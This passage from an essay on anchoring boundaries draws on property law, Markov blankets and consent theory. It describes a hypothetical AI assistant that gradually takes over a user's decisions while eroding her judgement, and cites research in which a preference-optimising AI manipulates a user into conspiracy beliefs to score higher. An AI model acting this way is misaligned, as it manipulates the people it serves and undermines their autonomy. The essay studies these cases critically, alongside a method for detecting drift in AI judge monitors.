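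Both governments submitted many maps. Some of Indonesia's showed the line running a few miles out to sea, and others showed it running almost to the Philippine boundary. The ICJ found nearly all the maps inconclusive because each had been drawn for its own purpose. The exception was a map attached to a British–Dutch agreement of 1915, the only map submitted that both powers had agreed on and that showed the area in question. On that map the line appeared to end at the coast, which supported the Court's conclusion that the treaty hadn't divided the islands between the two powers.

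An anchor needs a similar document, a description that both sides accepted at the time and attached to the rule. The description should also record what the owner cares about, which for a garden is ground she can walk on and keep other people off. Suppose it only reads "20 m from the house to the wooden fence". The neighbour could leave the wooden fence where it is and build a brick wall 3 m closer to the house. An inspector would still measure 20 m to the wooden fence, although the owner could no longer reach the last 3 m of her garden. The neighbour would have gerrymandered the boundary without changing the anchor or the description.

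This is easier to do with minds. A company could truthfully describe the woman in year 0 as "someone who took advice about money", and by that description she hasn't changed at all.

### When the interpreter changes

A fixed text still needs someone to apply it, and that person's standards can shift, as an inspector's might after getting used to a smaller garden. Stricter wording reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because someone still has to interpret the wording.

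A recent proposal for testing AI products offers a way to notice when a standard has changed. Companies often use one language model as a judge to score the answers that another gives to customers. If the scores fall, either the product has got worse or the judge has become stricter, perhaps because its supplier updated it without telling anyone. To distinguish the two, *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) sets aside a fixed collection of test items with human scores before monitoring begins. (Li calls them anchors, but they aren't states of a boundary.) The current judge scores one test item at every fifth position in the stream of work. The items and their human scores never change, so if the gap between the judge's scores and the human ones shifts systematically, the judge must have changed.

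A judge's average gap varies randomly from one batch of items to the next, which complicates this comparison. Li's method works like a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets, item after item, that the gap has shifted in a certain direction. An alarm sounds if the gambler reaches one hundred dollars. If the judge hasn't changed, the bets are fair or worse, and the chance of this ever happening is at most 1 in 100. Five scoring criteria and two directions require ten gamblers, so the total chance of a false alarm is at most 10 per cent, however long the monitoring goes on. When alarms sound for both the product and the judge, the method treats the judge as the cause if the judge's alarm came first or followed the product's within a set number of items.

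Li tested this on simulated streams of 1,200 items from two existing datasets, using 200 test items. One change of judge was a real switch between two versions of Gemini, Google's language model. The method detected the switch in all 60 runs on the first dataset, which contains answers to user requests, and in 50 of 60 on the second, which contains summaries. It never attributed the change to the product. Li acknowledges that this is partly because the new version was more lenient, and the product monitor reacts only to falling scores.

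The harder test gave the original judge a stricter prompt, which did make the product look worse. On the first dataset, the method correctly identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 runs when the judge's alarm could come up to 300 items late, and in 91 when it could come up to 50 items late. On the summaries, it was right in every run with the 300-item limit. (Li reports 240 out of 240, though the detailed results list only 120 such runs.) A common alternative, repeating an ordinary significance test after every new observation, raised false alarms in 75 per cent of the first dataset's streams in which nothing had changed.

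The idea in *Who Drifted* also applies to agent boundaries, though the paper isn't about them. When a council sets the anchor, it could also compile a file of fence photographs and record which fences a panel considers intact. Every later inspector would judge some of the photographs along with the real gardens. If an inspector passes fences that the panel failed, the council knows the standard has moved. For minds, the file could contain descriptions of cases of persuasion and manipulation, with the panel's verdicts.

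Li's method might mislead when the file is small. With only 50 test items, and one of them scored at every twentieth position, it blamed the product in 48 of 60 runs where an artificial shift had made the judge harsher. A council in that position would accuse neighbours when its own inspector had changed. The method also assumes that the judge treats test items like any others, which is plausible for a language model that can't tell which items are tests. But an inspector in the neighbour's pay could mark the photographs honestly and still pass the neighbour's fence. And if the panel's verdicts go out of date, an inspector who disagrees with them isn't necessarily wrong. Li suggests relabelling the items from time to time, which means moving the anchor.

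### Finding the same boundary again

So far we have assumed that an inspector can find the same boundary again years later. Map coordinates are enough for a garden, but not for a creature that moves. The reason, which Sam Eisenstat gives in *Agent boundaries aren't Markov blankets*, is that no fixed set of nodes can follow an agent that reacts to its surroundings.

A causal diagram can have one node for each small region of space at each moment. If a cat sits still, or walks along a known path at a known speed, we can draw a blanket around the nodes it will occupy. But the cat might go left if it hears a dog and right if it doesn't. A blanket around both paths would then include empty air, and one around only the places where the cat is certain to be would no longer contain it once it moved.

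Waiting to see which way the cat goes doesn't help, because a Markov blanket depends on the probabilities before anyone learns the outcome. Once we know every value, any set of nodes is trivially a blanket. Building a model with one node for "the cat at noon", wherever the cat is, requires us to already know how to pick out the cat, which is what we wanted the blanket for.

Wentworth replied that a blanket can be any suitable variable, so it can move with the cat, but he agreed that the simplest version of the idea leaves out something about where the agent is. Such a variable may also lose causal structure. One commenter suggested recovering that structure by building a simpler causal model on top of the detailed one, so that interventions in one correspond to interventions in the other, but nobody in the discussion worked this out.

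I think Wentworth's reply saves the basic idea of a fixed anchor. The rule-maker only has to fix the procedure $f_0$, which can follow the cat even though a fixed list of places can't. The rule-maker still has to write $f_0$ and decide in advance whether, say, a skin graft counts as skin.

Bruineberg and colleagues doubt that the mathematics of Markov blankets can determine where a boundary lies, because we have to pick what is inside before we can calculate the blanket. They criticize the neuroscientist Karl Friston, who treats Markov blankets as the real boundaries of living things. In one of his simulations, particles drift in a fluid and form a blob. To find its boundary, Friston took the eight most closely connected particles as the inside and traced which others affected them or were affected by them. But he chose the number eight, and he counted electrochemical forces between particles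 while ignoring mechanical ones. With other choices, he might have drawn the boundary elsewhere.

The standard definition can give odd results, as their example of a knee reflex shows. It defines the blanket around a node as the node's direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. If the inside is a patient's brain signal to move her leg, one of its effects is that nerve cells in her spine fire. The doctor's hammer hitting her knee also causes that firing, so the hammer belongs to the blanket. A rule that protected the blanket as calculated would therefore protect the hammer as part of the patient.

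They conclude that where the blanket falls depends at least partly on the modeller's choices, including which data to collect. For instance, a brain scan that records only blocks of tissue can't support a model of single nerve cells. They were not writing about rules that protect anyone, but their point is awkward for such rules, because whoever decides what to measure in year 0 has a good deal of influence over what the anchor will protect.

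I don't think this defeats fixed anchors, because a rule-maker also has to choose the tolerance, and a choice can be reasonable without being the only one possible. A neighbour or a company may prefer a different description once it knows which one would excuse what it has done. That is a reason to settle the description before anyone knows which one would help them, and not to let people who expect to gain from the choice of measurements make it.

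## Unjust or accidental starting points

Settling the description of a boundary in advance doesn't make the boundary fair. In the garden example, a fixed anchor protects all 20 m, although the late survey shows that the owner was only ever entitled to 18.5 m.

The survey changes who is in the wrong. Ignoring the sale and the landslip, suppose the neighbour has moved the fence 60 cm inward over 30 years. He broke the rule in year 6 if the movement is measured from the original fence. But going by the true property line, he has recovered less than half of his own land, and the garden still covers 90 cm of it. At 2 cm a year he would need 75 years to recover it all, but the fixed anchor stops him after 10 cm.

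People can object to a starting point because it was unjust or because it was merely accidental. If it was unjust, somebody had already lost what was theirs, perhaps through an honest mistake such as a misread map, so a corrected line would make a better anchor. An accidental start wrongs nobody. Suppose two families reach an empty valley a day apart, and the first fences off the half with the stream. There is no better past line to go back to, but the second family can still object that arriving a day late shouldn't bind their grandchildren.

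### Anchoring to a just history

Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the best-known libertarian defence of property rights, might seem to favour fixed anchors. It rests on three principles:

- *Acquisition* covers how a person may come to own something that nobody owned before.
- *Transfer* covers how a holding may pass from one person to another, for instance by sale or gift.
- *Rectification* covers what to do about holdings that came about in breach of the other two.

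In Nozick's theory, a holding is just if its owner acquired it justly from nature, or received it justly from someone whose own holding was just, and so on back to the first owner. In *Self-Ownership, World-Ownership, and Equality*, the socialist philosopher G. A. Cohen (1986) stresses that Nozick judges a distribution by the whole history of the things in it, not by need or effort. So we can't tell whether the holdings on a certain day were just unless we know how people came to have them.

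Write $R_t$ for the rightful state of the boundary at time $t$, which changes only through just transfers and rectification. Applied to boundaries, Nozick's theory gives the condition

$$d(X_t, R_t) \le \delta,$$

whereas a fixed anchor has $X_0$ in place of $R_t$. The two conditions agree only if the boundary was in its rightful place in year 0 and nothing has rightfully changed it since. In the garden, $X_0$ is 20 m and $R_0$ is 18.5 m.

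Cohen points out in *Nozick on Appropriation* that people can't make things out of nothing, so every private holding goes back to a moment when somebody took what nobody privately owned. Later transfers, however just, can pass on a title but can't create one. For example, if the metre of land that the garden's owner sold in year 12 lay along the misplaced fence, she sold land that wasn't hers, even if the sale was honest.

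### Worse off than what?

Nozick allows a person to become the first owner of something if this leaves nobody worse off than if it had stayed in general use. This is his version of John Locke's condition that a person who takes land must leave "enough, and as good" for others. Cohen illustrates it with a man who encloses a common beach, clears the litter every night and charges a dollar a day. If all the visitors would rather pay a dollar for the clean beach than use the old one free, he may keep the beach under Nozick's condition.

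Cohen objects to the state Nozick uses for comparison. He imagines two people who live off common land until one takes it all, reorganises the work and pays the other a wage. Cohen uses letters for the harvests, so the names and numbers here are invented to fit his conditions.

| What happens to the land | Ada's bushels | Ben's bushels |
|---|---|---|
| It stays in common use | 100 | 100 |
| Ada takes it | 150 | 110 |
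| Ben takes it and organises the work as well as Ada would | 110 | 150 |
| Ben takes it and organises the work better | 155 | 170 |
| Ben takes it and can't improve on common use | 100 | 100 |

Nozick's test compares Ben's position after Ada takes the land only with his position under common use. He gets 110 bushels instead of 100, so he has no grievance. Cohen calls this rule "first come, first served". If Ben is as good an organiser as Ada, he could have had 150 bushels by taking the land first. He may have held back out of consideration for her, in which case she profits from being more ruthless. If he is a better organiser, both would have been better off if he had taken the land, but she may still keep him out. Ada would pass the test even if she couldn't organise at all and hired Ben to plan the work for the same 110 bushels.

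Nozick also has to assume that nobody owned the land at the start. If Ada and Ben owned it jointly, Ada would need Ben's permission to take any of it, and he could bargain for more than 110 in return.

Cohen's objection was about the first ownership of land, but it is also relevant to rules for agent boundaries that compare an act with what would have happened otherwise, such as davidad's test for piercing. Whoever applies such a rule has to decide what other people would have done without the act, and the verdict can depend on that decision.

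The argument doesn't supply a better baseline, though. If we compare a system of ownership with every reasonable alternative, somebody would nearly always have done better under one of them. Cohen concludes that almost certainly no economic system could pass this test, and that we should give the test up. *Self-Ownership, World Ownership, Initial Acquisition*, a libertarian reply, grants that nobody can pass it and defends the philosopher Jan Narveson's view that first taking doesn't have to. That view avoids the argument about baselines, but it leaves little justification to offer Ben except that Ada got there first.

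### Existing holdings as the neutral point

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Lochner's Legacy* (1987) that protecting whatever people now hold is a way of taking sides, even if a rule-maker does it to stay out of these arguments. The title refers to *Lochner v. New York* (1905), in which the United States Supreme Court struck down a limit on bakers' working hours. As Bernstein (2003) summarises the argument in *Lochner's Legacy's Legacy*, the judges of that period thought of markets under the common law as part of nature, although they were a legal construct. The judges measured new laws against this baseline, which made redistribution look unconstitutional.

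Two US Supreme Court cases on minimum wages show how much can depend on the baseline. In 1923 the Court rejected a minimum wage for women because, in its view, the law made employers support poor workers. In 1937 it upheld one, reasoning that when wages are too low to live on, the public subsidises the employers. Between the two rulings, the Court's baseline had moved from the market wage to a living wage.

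Bernstein notes that scholars still debate what the error in *Lochner* was. Sunstein's point about baselines holds regardless of who is right about the history, but it shows only that existing holdings need a defence, and a good defence may exist.

The same issue arises for AI systems that protect boundaries. A commenter on *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* suggested that developers could build systems to match the boundaries that the law currently protects. As the commenter says, this would make the systems easier to deploy, but they would also defend boundaries that the law recognizes by mistake, such as those recorded wrongly in a land registry.

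### When circumstances overtake a wrong

Even if existing holdings have no special authority, Jeremy Waldron's *Superseding Historic Injustice* (1992) gives a reason to be cautious about anchoring to the last just state instead. Waldron imagines several groups on a savannah, each with its own waterhole. Out of greed, one group forces its way into another's waterhole and insists on sharing it. This is unjust because the intruders have plenty of water of their own. Then every waterhole except the shared one dries up. The intruders would now be entitled to a share even if they had never intruded, so their presence is no longer an injustice.

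Waldron's Supersession Thesis, as he later restated it in *Settlement, Return, and the Supersession Thesis*, holds that a situation can be unjust when somebody brings it about and yet coincide with what justice requires later. He developed it with the European settlement of indigenous peoples' lands in mind. Harrison (2021), in *Supersession, Reparations, and Restitution*, notes that Waldron's main case is the wrongful taking of Maori land in New Zealand, Waldron's home country.

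The thesis counts against restoring old boundaries as much as against preserving them. Suppose the landslip in year 22 destroys the garden owner's only path to the road, and the only other route crosses the disputed 1.5 m strip. She may have a fair claim to keep using the strip, even though the fence should never have enclosed it. Anchoring the boundary at 18.5 m would cut her off from the road, while anchoring it at 20 m would give her the strip because of where the fence stood, not because she needs access.

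It is doubtful how far the supersession thesis applies in practice. Patton, in *Historic Injustice and the Possibility of Supersession*, replies that Waldron shows only that supersession is possible in limited circumstances, and finds it unclear whether the colonisation of Australia meets them. *Supersession-Proof Reparations* (2025) argues against the thesis that redress for old injustices is still possible. Even in the waterhole story, the drought entitles the intruders to share the water but does not entitle them to drive the first group out.

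It also matters that nobody caused the drought. If the intruders had drained the other waterholes themselves, the thesis would seem to reward them for making things worse. A rule-maker who allowed for supersession would want to exclude changes the encroacher caused, and would have to investigate the past to identify them.

### Why keep an arbitrary line?

The classic defence of an arbitrary line comes from the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume. In *Of the rules, which determine property*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, he imagines strangers who form a society and agree to leave each other's possessions alone. They still have to settle who owns what. They could give each thing to the person it suits best, but it might suit several people equally, and everyone is biased in their own favour, so the rule would cause the quarrels it was supposed to prevent.

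Hume thinks people forming a society would quickly agree that everyone should keep what they now hold, because people become attached to what they have and can easily do without things they have never owned. Once the society exists, first possession becomes one of the grounds of ownership, partly because it "always engages the attention most".

Hume suspected that the imagination does more than public interest to fix rules like these. He pictures a German, a Frenchman and a Spaniard quarrelling over bottles of Rhenish, Burgundy and port. An umpire who wanted to look impartial would give each man the wine of his own country (Hume treats port as Spanish, though it is Portuguese). The German may prefer Burgundy, but the matching is obvious, so nobody can accuse the umpire of inventing it to favour a friend. A Schelling fence works in much the same way.

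Sometimes no starting point stands out enough to settle a dispute. In another of Hume's examples, two Greek colonies hear of a deserted city, and each sends a messenger to claim it. The slower runner, seeing that he will lose, throws his spear and lodges it in the city gate before his rival arrives. Hume thought it was impossible to say which colony owned the city. A rule of first possession can work only if both sides agree on what counts as possession.

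In *Of the transference of property by consent*, Hume admits that such rules depend very much on chance and often leave people with things that don't suit them. His remedy is voluntary exchange, which the next section covers.

He was much less relaxed about injustice. Once a society exists, he wrote, nothing could be more harmful than to go on assigning property to whoever currently holds it, because this would rule out restitution and reward every wrong. In the terms used here, he was warning against a moving anchor. Hume's reasoning therefore favours an anchor that people fix once, when they first set up rules of property. It gives less support to the anchor in the garden, where there were already deeds in year 0 and the fence was in the wrong place according to them. (Hume also accepted that long possession can create a title, an idea that returns with decaying budgets.)

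### Colonial borders

Governments and judges have used similar reasoning for whole countries. Under the principle of *uti possidetis juris*, a new state keeps the borders its territory had at independence, even if they were only lines between districts of the same empire. Spain's former colonies in America adopted the principle in the nineteenth century. In 1964, African governments meeting in Cairo likewise pledged to respect the frontiers that existed at independence.

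In the International Court of Justice's *Frontier Dispute* (1986), five judges drew the disputed part of the border between Burkina Faso and Mali, both formerly part of French West Africa. They said that the principle exists to stop new states from destroying themselves in wars over borders once the colonial power has left. They admitted that it seems to conflict outright with the right of peoples to self-determination, but answered that African states had chosen it deliberately because they needed stability to survive, develop and secure their independence.

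The judges compared the inherited territory to a photograph and wrote that the principle "stops the clock, but does not put back the hands". In this report's terms, the principle is an anchor fixed at the date of independence.

The judges had difficulty establishing where the border lay at independence in 1960. France created the colony of Upper Volta, now Burkina Faso, in 1919, abolished it in 1932 and divided its land among the neighbouring colonies, then restored it in 1947 with its 1932 boundaries. The judges therefore had to reconstruct lines nearly thirty years older than independence. A 1935 order described a boundary by reference to a pool called Kétiouaire, but none of the maps showed it, and the local people investigators asked had never heard of it. Another pool, Soum, clearly lay on the frontier, but no colonial document showed where the line crossed it, so the judges divided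 it equally between the two countries.

In the 1986 frontier dispute between Burkina Faso and Mali, judges at the International Court of Justice acknowledged the "obvious deficiencies" of many colonial borders, which often make little ethnic, geographical or administrative sense. But they held that fairness could not justify changing an established frontier. The two governments could still change it by agreement.

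The case is mixed evidence that the principle keeps the peace. Fighting broke out again while the judges were considering the case, so the principle did not prevent violence where the two sides disagreed about the line. Afterwards, both countries accepted the judgment and a joint commission marked the border, according to Sovereign Limits' *Burkina Faso–Mali*, a short profile of the boundary. We can't infer from one border how many wars the principle has prevented elsewhere.

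Keeping colonial borders has caused harm. Those borders split the Somali people between several countries. Somalia rejected the Cairo pledge and in 1977 invaded Ethiopia to take a region where many Somalis lived. The international lawyer Steven Ratner argued in *Drawing a Better Line* (1996) that when states break up, keeping the old internal borders can leave large groups unhappy with their place in the new countries and gives leaders an excuse not to discuss even small adjustments. An accidental line may prevent quarrels among people who, like Hume's strangers, don't much mind where it runs, but it may still cause a war when people care about its position.

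### Correcting the starting point

One remedy is to correct the boundary before setting the anchor. The council would survey the garden, move the fence to 18.5 m and protect that position from then on, so an inspector would need only a tape measure to check it.

However, the inquiry takes time, and the boundary needs protection in the meantime. When fighting broke out between Burkina Faso and Mali, the Court told both sides to withdraw their troops to agreed positions, which it would choose itself if they couldn't agree. The order did not decide who owned the land. A council could similarly protect the fence where it stands for two years while neighbours bring their claims, and fix the anchor only after hearing them. The garden's survey comes too late for that, so the council would also need some power to reopen the question when new evidence appears.

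Another repair is to anchor to the rightful state $R_t$, whether or not anybody knows what it is. The late survey would then cause no difficulty, because the anchor was at 18.5 m all along. But nobody can see $R_t$ by looking at the ground. Cohen remarks that the history Nozick's theory relies on is largely inaccessible, though he doesn't think this refutes the theory, since justice may by nature be hard to discover. Inaccessibility is a much more serious fault in a rule that inspectors have to apply every year. Suppose old records place the true line within 50 cm of the original fence, on either side. With a tolerance of 10 cm, an inspector can be certain of a violation only when the fence has moved more than 60 cm. The neighbour could complete his 30 years of moves without exceeding that distance.

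Both repairs also need a prior theory of who is entitled to what. Nozick would trace the garden back to its first owner and ask whether that person's claim left anyone worse off. Someone who thinks everybody originally owned the earth jointly would ask whether the others agreed to that claim. Waldron would look at present circumstances. These approaches could put the rightful fence in three different places.

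Still, people who disagree about the origins of property can agree that someone misread a map. The owner and the neighbour both accept the deeds, which give 18.5 m. So a council could correct the errors it can settle by rules both sides accept, and then fix the anchor. It could deal with accidental starting points by other means. In the valley, for example, the Tuesday family could pay the others for the stream every year, without anybody moving a fence.

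A fixed anchor also doesn't have to settle who deserves the land. It can just forbid people to move the fence on their own authority. The neighbour was right about the 1.5 m, though he didn't know it, but he could have taken his deed to court instead of secretly moving the fence 2 cm every year. This defence depends on access to a court. If the people who lost their land have nowhere to bring a claim, as was true of many colonised peoples, a rule against moving the boundary mainly protects those who took it.

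### Bodies and minds

Accidental starting points are less of a problem for bodies than for land. Cohen asks readers to imagine that eye transplants are easy and the state holds a lottery whose losers must each give an eye to a blind person. People with two good eyes are lucky to have them, and they need the second eye less than a blind person needs a first. Yet even many egalitarians hesitate to say that a blind person has an equal claim to that second eye. Cohen thinks a person has at least a plausible claim to decide what happens to their arm because it is theirs, whereas nobody starts with a comparable tie to a piece of land.

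Left-libertarians base their position on this contrast. *Left Libertarianism* (Fried, 2015) describes them as defending a strong right of self-ownership while denying that anyone has a right to a disproportionate share of the world's resources. Cohen is more cautious. He says the eye lottery doesn't prove self-ownership, because we could also reject the lottery on the ground that two eyes are a basic need and people owe help to others only after meeting their own basic needs.

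Bodies can have unjust starting points too. If a factory poisoned a town with lead before year 0, a fixed anchor counts the lead in people's blood as part of their intact state and lets the factory add more, up to the tolerance. But doctors can recognise lead poisoning without a theory of property, so a rule-maker could anchor to a healthy level instead.

The commenter who suggested following current law also asked when a fetus gets its own boundary, and how much alcohol one person can give another before it counts as a violation. Biology alone probably won't settle either question, so some convention remains even here.

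An unjust starting point is harder to correct when it lies in a person's beliefs. If a government raised someone on propaganda before year 0, a fixed anchor protects the convictions it gave her, and a teacher who talks her out of them might count as the encroacher. Correcting for the propaganda would require knowing what she would otherwise have believed, which no medical test can show.

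## Consent and growth

Hume's remedy for an arbitrary starting point was to let people change it through trade. In year 12, the garden's owner sold a strip 1 m wide. That sale alone puts the boundary ten times further from its anchor than the tolerance allows. A bare fixed anchor takes no account of consent, so an inspector with only a tape measure and the year-0 survey would report the buyer for encroachment.

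*What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* gives a bodily example of the same problem, in which a patient wants a surgeon to cut out a tumour but an "overzealous boundary-protector" stops the blade at the skin. davidad's answer is what he calls boundary protocols, which are roughly procedures that let agents safely open their boundaries to each other. The idea comes from Critch, and davidad thinks it would improve on his own simpler notion of boundaries if it worked, but he doesn't yet see how to fill in the mathematics.

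A surgeon's cut heals, but exchanging DNA permanently changes Critch's two paramecia. They close their membranes afterward, but each now carries some of the other's genes. Nothing went wrong on Critch's account, yet if the anchor dates from before they met, both will count as damaged for the rest of their lives.

### Boundaries that open and rebuild

Critch also applies the idea to preferences. Letting someone else change what you want is a way of opening a boundary, and he calls it a profound kind of vulnerability. But he thinks it helps people cooperate, because those who come to want the same things get along more easily. He compares this to an embryo, whose cells open channels to their neighbours to build a body together. The same channels play a part in the growth of cancers, so openness can also be dangerous. Critch would like a rule for how far preferences should shift, similar to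 Bayes' theorem for updating beliefs on new evidence, but he doesn't have one.

If a rule-maker fixed an anchor for someone's preferences and ignored consent, a long friendship would look like slow encroachment.

A commenter on Critch's formal definition thinks that even Critch starts from the wrong place. The commenter compares boundaries to cars, which are so useful that people might forget to get out of them, and warns that overusing boundaries makes people lonely. On this view, we should ask which boundaries suit our situation and goals, instead of fixing the boundaries first and then working out how to cooperate across them. This is a fair criticism of anyone who values the anchor for its own sake, but it is risky advice for a rule-maker, because a neighbour who wants more land would gladly reopen the question of which boundaries suit everyone.

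Living things also change their boundaries without help from others. *Boundaries and borders gone! But life goes on* (2022), a commentary on the paper by Bruineberg and colleagues, points out that organisms, unlike machines, continually destroy and rebuild their boundaries. It concludes that organisms have no stable Markov blankets. A person replaces the outer layer of her skin in a month or two, so an anchor for her body has to record what the skin does, such as keeping blood in and bacteria out, rather than which cells do it.

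### The consent ledger

A consent ledger is a record that adjusts a fixed anchor only for changes the protected agent has validly accepted. For a quantity like the width of a garden, let $c_i$ be the change that the owner accepted at time $t_i$. The adjusted anchor and the condition are then

$$A_t = X_0 + \sum_{t_i \le t} c_i, \qquad d(X_t, A_t) \le \delta.$$

When the owner sells the strip, a ledger entry of −1 m reduces the anchor to 19 m. The neighbour's encroachment of 2 cm a year is never entered, because the owner didn't agree to it. The table leaves out the landslip and the late survey, and compares the ledger with two other ways of handling the sale.

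| Anchor after the sale | Distance in year 12 | Distance in year 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Still 20 m (bare fixed anchor) | 1.24 m | 1.60 m |
| 19 m (consent ledger) | 24 cm | 60 cm |
| 18.76 m (the width on the day of the sale) | 0 | 36 cm |

If a council saved work by measuring the garden on the day of the sale and adopting the result, it would forgive the 24 cm that the neighbour had already taken. With the ledger, the owner gives up only what she sold, and an inspector still measures all of the neighbour's moves.

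Entries in the ledger need to record the terms of each change as well as its size. A patient who agrees to have her appendix removed also agrees to an incision, on the understanding that it will be closed. Her ledger would have a permanent entry for the appendix and a temporary one for the incision. If the surgeon also removes a kidney, no entry covers it. The ledger can also include a hearing aid or notebook that a description from year 0 leaves out.

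The ledger works roughly like Nozick's principle of transfer, but it starts from the fence of year 0 whether or not that line was just. It also depends on what "validly" means. The owner's consent to the sale wouldn't count if the buyer had held a gun to her head or lied about what she was signing. Courts have long experience with such cases. It is harder to judge consent when an encroachment gradually changes how the person gives it.

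### Consent that wears down

Suppose a woman makes 100 decisions a week, about meals, messages, money and so on. She starts using an AI assistant, and each week it asks to take over one more. She agrees every time. By week 60 she makes 40 decisions herself, and by week 100, just under two years in, she makes none.

If every agreement goes into the ledger, the anchor falls from 100 to 99, then to 98, and so on. The distance between her boundary and its anchor is zero every week, so the ledger has become a moving anchor.

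There may be nothing wrong with this. She may care little about most of these decisions and enjoy the free time. But by week 70 the assistant is probably preparing the summary she reads before deciding whether to hand over decision 71, and she is badly out of practice at judging such things without it. She also agreed to each of the 70 transfers separately, and perhaps nobody ever asked her about all 70 together. Putting the running total in every request would be an easy improvement, but Quinn's self-torturer could always check how far she had come and still kept going.

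One could test whether her consent is valid in at least three ways:

- *Present consent* asks whether she agrees now.
- *Earlier consent* asks whether she would have accepted the present arrangement before she started.
- *Uninfluenced consent* asks whether she would agree now if the assistant had played no part in forming her view.

Suppose that at the start she would have accepted handing over at most 30 decisions. Since then she has taken a demanding job, and without the assistant's influence she would now accept 45. The assistant never has to stop under the first test, but it has to stop after week 30 under the second and after week 45 under the third.

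Present consent is by far the easiest to check, because an inspector can ask the person. The other two tests usually depend on hypothetical consent, which nobody actually gave. The philosopher David Enoch finds this puzzling, because hypothetical consent seems to matter in many cases, even though there seem to be principled reasons why it can't. One of his examples is an unconscious patient who needs a blood transfusion to survive. Doctors normally need consent for a transfusion, and she can't give it.

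Enoch defends hypothetical consent by separating two concerns about autonomy: sovereignty, which is roughly having the final say, and non-alienation, which is roughly living in line with one's deepest commitments. This distinction suggests a limit on the second and third tests. An inspector who overrules the woman in week 31 because of what she would once have said may be protecting her commitments, but he is taking the final say away from her. A doctor treating the unconscious patient doesn't have to overrule anything the patient is saying.

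An inspector could estimate whether a user would consent without the assistant's influence by switching it off for a month and then asking her again. But a month may not restore habits of judgement that she lost over a year, and she might say yes only because she can no longer cope without it.

### How much authority does an earlier self have?

Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, describes a young nineteenth-century Russian socialist who expects to inherit vast estates. He wants to give the land to the peasants but fears that his ideals will fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He then asks her to promise never to consent, even if he changes his mind and asks her to. In middle age, he asks for her consent. Parfit thinks she might reasonably consider herself still bound, because she made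 her promise to a young man who has, in a sense, ceased to exist, and her cynical husband can't release her on the young man's behalf.

The story relies on a distinction between two relations that can hold over a person's life. *Connectedness* consists of direct links, such as remembering an experience, acting on an earlier intention or keeping a character trait, and there can be more or fewer of them. *Continuity* is a chain of such links. Someone who has forgotten a certain day 30 years ago still has continuity of memory with it if, on each day since, they remembered the day before.

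Parfit was writing about personal identity, but his two relations resemble the two types of anchor. Continuity depends on how each day relates to the one before, while connectedness depends on how the present relates directly to the past. By week 100, the woman with the assistant could still be fully continuous with her earlier self but have little in common with her.

However, Parfit's view also weakens the earlier self's authority. If a man's middle-aged self is almost another person, it's unclear why the young man should decide for him. Parfit says that someone who makes a promise on behalf of "all my later selves" can plausibly bind only the present one. Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, uses this point to object to the story, and argues that the estates belong to the later self by the time they are inherited, so the young man has signed away someone else's property.

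Beck adds that the wife has probably also changed a lot in twenty years. If she has become a new self, the old promise no longer binds her. If she and her husband have each changed only in part, she keeps some of her obligation and he keeps some of his power to release her from it. Beck sees no way to tell which prevails.

An anchor based on a person's earlier mind becomes harder to justify as she changes, because her earlier self has a weaker claim to speak for her. A manipulator who changed her completely would therefore weaken that claim the most. To avoid rewarding him, a rule-maker has to consider the cause of the change as well as its size.

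The philosopher L. A. Paul's work on transformative experience gives another reason to doubt the earlier self. An experience is epistemically transformative if it teaches you what something is like and you couldn't have learned this any other way. It is personally transformative if it changes your core preferences or goals. Falling in love for the first time can be both, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*. The standard example of a personal transformation is having a child, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Transformative Experience* notes that you can't learn beforehand from other people's accounts what being a parent will be like for you.

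A woman of 25 who prizes her independence might say she would never accept a life in which somebody else decides when she sleeps. At 35, with a baby, she may accept that life wholeheartedly. A rule that protects her according to what she would have accepted at 25 relies on the judgment of someone who didn't know what that life was like. Sebo and Paul (2019), in *Effective altruism and transformative experience*, raise the same doubt about rational choice when they ask whether it should rest only on the preferences a person has before such a change.

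The assistant's takeover might be transformative too. A company could argue that nobody can appreciate a life free of small decisions without having lived it. But if that argument were enough to excuse the takeover, it would excuse any encroachment that left the victim content.

### Binding oneself in advance

The best case for the earlier self comes from precommitment. Ulysses told his sailors to tie him to the mast, so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them, and to ignore his pleas for release. A "Ulysses contract" is now an instruction that someone gives in advance and asks others to enforce against her own later wishes. Parfit's everyday example is a smoker who asks a friend never to give him cigarettes, even if he begs.

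Such an instruction is actual consent, so nobody has to guess what the earlier self would have said. In week 0 the woman could write that the assistant must not hold more than 30 decisions unless she first spends two months without it and still wants it to hold more. She would set her own tolerance, and her reason for choosing 30 would hardly matter.

Parfit explains that the friend should refuse the cigarettes because addiction clouds judgement, as do extreme pain and extraordinary temptation. Most people believe that someone who received a promise can cancel it if nothing is clouding their judgement. So the instruction from week 0 has the most force if the assistant has damaged her judgement, and much less if she has calmly changed her mind. The inspector again has to find out why she now disagrees with her earlier self.

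*How should we treat our future selves?* proposes a right to an "open present", a later self's claim to live by her own principles. This counts against long Ulysses contracts. But under the same theory, people must also avoid choices that would destroy their future ability to act on any principles, so the woman should probably not hand over all 100 decisions. A contract that left her some of the decisions would protect her later self's freedom more than it limited it. The Russian's document is different because it permanently gives away his later self's land.

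### Why no single test is safe

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies the closely related problem of which of a person's preferences an AI system should satisfy if it can change those preferences. Its opening example is a Ulysses contract. Alice asks her assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food, and later tells it to forget that and order her some fast food.

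Carroll and colleagues model a person as having a cognitive state $\theta_t$ at each step, which covers preferences, beliefs and moods. The AI's action can alter the outside world and the person's next cognitive state. Because the same event can be good by one state's standards and bad by another's, the designer has to choose which state's standards to use. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways to choose, and four of them correspond roughly to the three tests above. They were writing about what an AI should maximise, whereas a boundary constraint forbids certain actions, but their examples apply fairly well to boundary constraints too.

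Present consent corresponds to scoring each step by the person's preferences at that step. In the example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories, which he doesn't want to see. The first exposure scores −100 but turns him into a conspiracy theorist, so every later exposure scores +100. After three steps the total is +100, so an AI that looks at least three steps ahead will convert him. Similarly, an assistant that needs only the woman's present agreement has a reason to make her more agreeable.

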